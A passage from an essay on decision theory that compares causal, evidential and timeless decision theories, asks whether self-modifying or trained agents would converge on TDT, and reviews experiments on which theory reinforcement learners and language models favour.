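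The defence blocks Elga's conclusion, but the chain still applies within the Newcomb bet. If the agent is 90% sure of D on the supposition that it keeps its arm down, then P_down(not D) is 10%, so D can be at most about 10% likely on the supposition that it raises its arm. The agent therefore has to think that a theory it strongly believes would probably be false if it raised its arm. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if someone had acted otherwise, and argues that deliberation can proceed without an answer. That may be true of deciding on a trip to Secaucus, but the probabilities in Elga's Newcomb bet already imply an answer.

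The philosopher James Joyce offers another defense of CDT. He argues that if D is true, one of the options was never possible, so the agent wasn't really making a decision and should consider only the cases in which D is false. Kment objects with an example in which betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. An agent that is almost certain of determinism but considers only the cases in which it is false would bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

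### Kment's mixture

Under Kment's own theory, an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, and ignore cases in which those facts rule out the act it is evaluating. The agent should then use EDT if it is certain that these facts determine its act, CDT if it is certain that they don't, and a weighted average of the two if it is unsure.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, suppose that the agent begins by thinking the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty:

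| What the agent is certain of | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The past determines its choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The past leaves its choice open | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The lower row applies even if the past makes one choice 99.99% likely. Critics find it implausible that the last 0.01% should matter so much. Kment answers that the relevant conditional probabilities also jump when the likelihood reaches 100%. This explains the jump but doesn't make the advice easier to accept.

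Kment's theory can also recommend denying something the agent believes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and guarantees that you will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and guarantees that you will assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and leaves you a one in seven chance of asserting it. L is 70% likely, and your act is no evidence about it, so EDT and TDT recommend asserting it. Kment ignores the 60% case when he evaluates asserting L, because asserting it would then be impossible, and he ignores the 10% case when he evaluates denying it for the same reason. Asserting L then has a 25% chance of being right and denying it has a 33% chance, so he recommends denying it. He finds this plausible on reflection, though many people would count it against his theory.

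If nothing causes anything, then on Kment's theory no fact is an effect of the agent's decision, so tomorrow's facts count as unaffected along with yesterday's. Those facts include the agent's bank balance and its memory of what it chose, and together with the laws they will normally settle what it did. Kment's theory therefore implies that the agent should follow EDT, not TDT, although he doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

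TDT's advantage over EDT in cases like Yudkowsky's ice cream problem depends on knowing which way causation runs, so TDT loses that advantage when causal order fails. The best remaining candidate for a case where TDT does better is the choice between envelopes that depends on a digit of π, but TDT would need an account of logical order there, and it doesn't yet have one.

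## Whether agents would come to use timeless decision theory

The LessWrong claim can also be read as a prediction that capable agents will end up using TDT. A CDT agent might rewrite itself to use TDT, competition might remove agents that use other decision theories, or training might produce TDT without anyone intending it.

### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Causal theorists concede that a CDT agent has good reason to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. If the agent can edit its own program, it only has to add an exception for Newcomb's problem.

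Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one, but he doesn't think this is always a fault. He imagines a superintelligence that reads a mother's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless the mother picks a box for one specific reason, that its label comes first in the alphabet. If she could rewrite her own mind to choose this way, she should, but that wouldn't mean she had been choosing badly before. He therefore sets aside problems that reward how an agent decides rather than what it decides, and calls the rest "decision-determined".

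CDT agents do as well as any others in a narrower class of "action-determined" problems, where the payoff depends only on what the agent has actually done. An agent that expected to face only these problems would have no reason to give up CDT. Newcomb's problem belongs to the wider class, although Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin. The payoff therefore depends partly on how the agent decides.

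EDT agents can also have a reason to rewrite themselves. In the ice cream problem, an EDT agent that hasn't yet drunk its soda would rather commit to vanilla than to chocolate, because committing at that point gives no evidence about which soda it will get.

Yudkowsky concludes that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent if their only alternative were to stay as they are. He supports this with particular decision problems, since he knows of no formal method for comparing the value of whole decision procedures. He also allows that a CDT agent might prefer some other procedure to both its current one and a version patched to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

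### The forward-only hybrid

Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives that name to the successor a CDT agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem. In the LessWrong exchange, the sceptic described an agent of this kind, and the thread's author named it PCFTDT, for "Past Causal Future Timeless Decision Theory". It takes one box if the predictor makes its forecast after the successor is written, and both boxes if the forecast came earlier.

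Suppose an agent will play two Newcomb games against a perfect predictor. On Monday the predictor forecasts the agent's choice in the first game. On Tuesday the agent may rewrite itself. On Wednesday the predictor forecasts the agent's choice in the second game, and on Thursday the agent plays both games.

| Procedure used on Thursday | First game | Second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
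| Forward-only hybrid | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

TDT earns the most, yet a CDT agent choosing on Tuesday picks the hybrid. By then, the predictor has already filled Monday's box or left it empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full, which CDT holds fixed for every rewrite:

- Stay with CDT: p × $1,000,000 + $2,000
- Become the hybrid: p × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000
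- Become a TDT agent: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000,000

The hybrid beats TDT by $1,000 whatever p is, because a TDT agent would pass up $1,000 in the first game. If the hybrid were not an option, the CDT agent would choose TDT, which is $998,000 better than staying with CDT. Yudkowsky's result therefore holds for the choice he describes, but it doesn't show that a CDT agent free to write any program would write TDT.

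A perfect predictor would have foreseen on Monday how the agent would rewrite itself on Tuesday, so an agent that became a TDT agent would find a million dollars in both opaque boxes. The CDT agent can know this and still choose the hybrid, because it ignores what its rewrite indicates about Monday's forecast. Choosing a successor is itself a Newcomb problem, and the CDT agent treats it like any other. An EDT agent offered the same three procedures would choose TDT, because becoming a TDT agent would be strong evidence that Monday's box contains a million dollars.

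What the rewrite can affect matters more than whether it comes before the forecast. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's program on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the predictor uses the copy to make a forecast on Friday. The rewrite can't change the copy, so the CDT agent wants its successor to take both boxes in that game, even though the forecast comes later. For the same reason, it would want its successor to defect against a twin that already exists and runs separately.

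### The convergence dispute

The issue was whether TDT is "instrumentally convergent", meaning useful for so many goals that agents would tend to adopt it whatever they wanted. The sceptic granted that self-modification could lead an agent to the hybrid, but denied that it leads to full TDT.

The thread's author replied that an AI might already have learned TDT by the time it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to switch to the hybrid. The sceptic answered that learning about TDT doesn't make an agent use it. A historian can understand the divine right of kings without becoming a royalist, and a CDT agent can work out what TDT recommends and still not do it. The author said that learning about TDT could at least allow an agent to adopt it, but that is a much weaker claim than predicting that agents will adopt it.

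The author was right that a TDT agent wouldn't choose to become the hybrid in the two-game example. It calculates that staying as it is pays $2,000,000, while becoming the hybrid pays $1,001,000. But this means the outcome depends on which decision theory the agent starts with. A CDT agent becomes a hybrid, a TDT agent stays a TDT agent, and neither then has a reason to adopt the other's theory.

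TDT isn't always stable either. If a TDT agent expects to face counterfactual mugging, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the coin toss so that it will pay on tails, as a UDT agent would. If agents keep improving themselves in advance, they may eventually replace TDT with a more updateless theory.

The author also argued that a process that favours successful agents would select TDT agents because they "win", and asked what process would select hybrids but not TDT agents. This is a good question about competition, because both kinds of agent take one box when the forecast comes after they have adopted their procedures. But the sceptic's case for the hybrid requires only one CDT agent with access to its own program, so it doesn't depend on competition.

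### Winning and being selected

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) puts FDT, TDT's successor, in direct competition with CDT and EDT. He argues on pragmatic grounds that agents should use whichever theory best maximises expected utility, and reports that FDT also performs well in more classical game theory problems.

How well a theory does in such a competition depends on who meets whom and what they know about each other. Take a large population of TDT and CDT agents who meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the smaller payoffs used earlier. Let x be the share of TDT agents. If TDT agents can recognise one another, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else:

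- TDT agent: x × 2 + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 + x
- CDT agent: 1

If agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, the TDT share grows from any starting point.

Now suppose nobody can tell who is who. A TDT agent that knows x will cooperate if x is above one half. With x at 60%, the payoffs are:

- TDT agent: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- CDT agent: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

CDT agents now have more offspring. By their own theory, the TDT agents aren't making a mistake by cooperating, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. But their cooperation helps CDT agents even more than it helps TDT agents, so the TDT share of the population falls until TDT agents are no longer a majority. They then defect too, and both types get the same payoff. TDT can therefore recommend the better choice for its users even when selection favours their rivals.

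Another complication, raised in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, is that real predictors would make mistakes and would probably find some ways of thinking easier to predict than others. Some might even want to eliminate agents they couldn't predict. The most successful decision procedure could then be one that is easy to predict, regardless of how well it does on idealised problems. Yudkowsky would call such contests unfair, but evolution could still favour the agents that win them.

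### What reinforcement learners converge to

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. The program needs no built-in decision theory, so researchers can observe which theory its behaviour comes to resemble. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) was an early test that gave Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma to simple, unmodified learners. They learned the action with the highest expected utility, and the results depended heavily on what the experimenters rewarded and how.

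Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove more general results. They study environments that respond both to an agent's action and to its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. In their practical example, other drivers notice nothing if a self-driving car drives cautiously on a few randomly chosen days, but if everyone knows that cars of this type are always cautious, people start cutting in front of them.

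In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action it will draw from it. Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, whichever action the agent then takes. Taking one box pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are:

- One box: 10x
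- Two boxes: 10x + 5
- The policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to take one box every time, which pays 10. But under any given policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. A learner that estimates the value of each action therefore keeps shifting towards taking both, and its average reward falls towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each action the learner takes is the best one given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, forms accurate estimates, and increasingly chooses the action it estimates to be best. In their Newcomb game, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. When a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those from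 which neither player could gain by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

A learner could end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem in two ways. It might stop exploring while it happens to be taking one box, and never discover that taking both would pay more. Or the predictor might forecast each individual action with fixed accuracy, as in most versions of the problem. Taking one box is then followed by more money on average, and an ordinary learner can find this out by trying both actions.

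Oesterheld (2019) adds that an agent's behaviour can depend on its overseer's decision theory. If the overseer rewards an action according to its expected utility, somebody has to decide how to calculate that utility, so the agent may act on its overseer's decision theory or its own, depending on the situation.

Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020) proposes an agent that learns where the non-causal arrows go. Like a CDT agent, it cuts the arrows into its decision. It then considers possible arrows from its decision to every other variable, and learns from experience which graph predicts best. In Newcomb's problem, after taking one box a few times and two boxes a few times, it finds that a graph with an arrow from its decision to the forecast is more accurate, and it takes one box from then on. It also learns to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because it observes that the two of them always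 make the same choice.

Armstrong's result looks like the opposite of what Bell and colleagues found because the predictors differ. Armstrong's agent learns the arrow because the forecast matches its action on each trial. If the predictor knew only the agent's probabilities, and the agent varied its actions at random, the agent would see no connection between a particular action and the forecast.

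Armstrong's agent would not become a full TDT agent from experience alone. At first it has no reason to treat what happens to similar agents as evidence about itself, so it has to learn to do so. It may never learn about links it can't test, such as a deal with somebody in a disconnected world whose response it will never see. Armstrong suggests giving it suitable initial probabilities, or facts about when two algorithms are equivalent. That could bring it close to TDT or UDT, but a designer would then have supplied much of what the agent was supposed to discover.

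*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also looks for learners suited to these problems. It includes Newcomb's problem among its cases and argues that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the problem's causal structure. Its infra-Bayesian agents are another alternative to TDT.

### Which theory language models favour

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about Newcomb's problem, so they provide a partial test of the sceptic's point that an agent can learn a theory without adopting it. The main test of their understanding is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 of these have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning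 Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly, which a model could do whichever theory it favoured.

According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that models with better scores, both in decision theory and in general, were more likely to take one box. This could be because capable reasoners converge on a theory like TDT, or because the newer models had absorbed more text by people who favour such theories.

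In informal tests, most language models gave the same combination of answers as TDT. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes a test of seven leading models from early 2026, all of which took one box. The author then asked about a version of the gum problem in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Six models said they would smoke, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. However, some defenders of EDT think that EDT recommends smoking too.

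The author also cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, which the author took as a sign that they had not been choosing on principle. But with a predictor that is 99% accurate, as DeepSeek assumed, the expected payoffs are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

TDT and EDT agents would also switch to taking both boxes, because taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok reached much the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends at that accuracy. This suggests that a model can favour one-boxing without following the calculation meant to justify it.

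*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) found that every model its author tried took one box in Newcomb's problem, though none cited functional decision theory (FDT). The author warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. A commenter said that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong and rare among academic philosophers. LessWrong posts in the training data are therefore likely part of the explanation.

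DTBench has problems as a measure of attitudes. It scores answers by whether they agree with EDT or CDT, so a model that takes one box for TDT's reasons counts as agreeing with EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also describes questions that measure something other than attitudes. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce behaviour closer to CDT than to EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but somebody who rejected CDT could easily give the same answer.

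### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on whether training can change which decision theory a model prefers. The experimenters gave Kimi K2.6 prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of the same model reading the same instructions. In one, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other got −1.

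For each prompt, the model produced 16 responses. The experimenters graded each response by how it would have done, on average, against the others, and reinforced those with above-average grades. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, the grades are:

- Cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07
- Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

The average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely, even though a model that always cooperated would get 1 and one that always defected would get 0. This happens because each response does better by defecting, given what the others do, and training never compares whole policies. CDT agents gain in the same way in the mixed population described earlier.

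After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The change therefore extended beyond the games to abstract questions about decision theory. The experimenters chose a simplified set-up so that observing the effect would take few resources, and they don't claim that ordinary training has an effect of this size.

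Even the new preference depended on the wording. Kimi called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 afterwards. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. An agent with a settled decision theory should not answer these questions so differently.

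For comparison, the experimenters asked two models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. This supports the prediction that capable models will favour something close to TDT, but the Kimi experiment shows that a modest amount of training can push a model away from such theories.

Models' behavior in games with one another may be better evidence than their statements about decision theories. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. One of its similarity measures is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. Cooperating more with similar partners fits both TDT and EDT. A TDT agent would still need to know whether two models that usually agree are running the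 same computation in that game.

### Whether it matters that reality is non-causal

None of these training results depends on whether physics contains causes. The calculation by Bell and colleagues uses only policies, actions and rewards. Kimi's graders would have reinforced the same responses whatever the experimenters believed about causation. Armstrong's agent doesn't need to know whether its extra arrows represent signals into the past, accurate predictors or something stranger. He suggests that people who met such predictors every day would have a different view of causality, but they would have learned it from experience.

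Removing causes from the fundamental laws doesn't turn the hybrid into TDT as long as the agent still has forward-looking counterfactuals. The argument for the hybrid seems more vulnerable because a CDT agent rewrites itself to cause later forecasts to change, but an agent that denied causation and used CFDT, van 't Hoff's theory, would do much the same. On Tuesday, it would reason that Wednesday's forecast would be different if it rewrote itself, while Monday's forecast is already part of the large-scale present. It would therefore also prefer the hybrid to TDT by $1,000.

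The thread's author made a better point by asking what the hybrid would do where past and future are not clearly separated. If there were no fact about whether a forecast came before or after the rewrite, the hybrid's rule would give no answer. In a universe with time loops, the rewrite might affect Monday's forecast. A CDT agent that accepted backward causation would then want a successor that took one box in both games, just as a TDT agent would. But it would want this because its rewrite had more effects than usual, so the example gives no reason to expect the same result in a world without causes.
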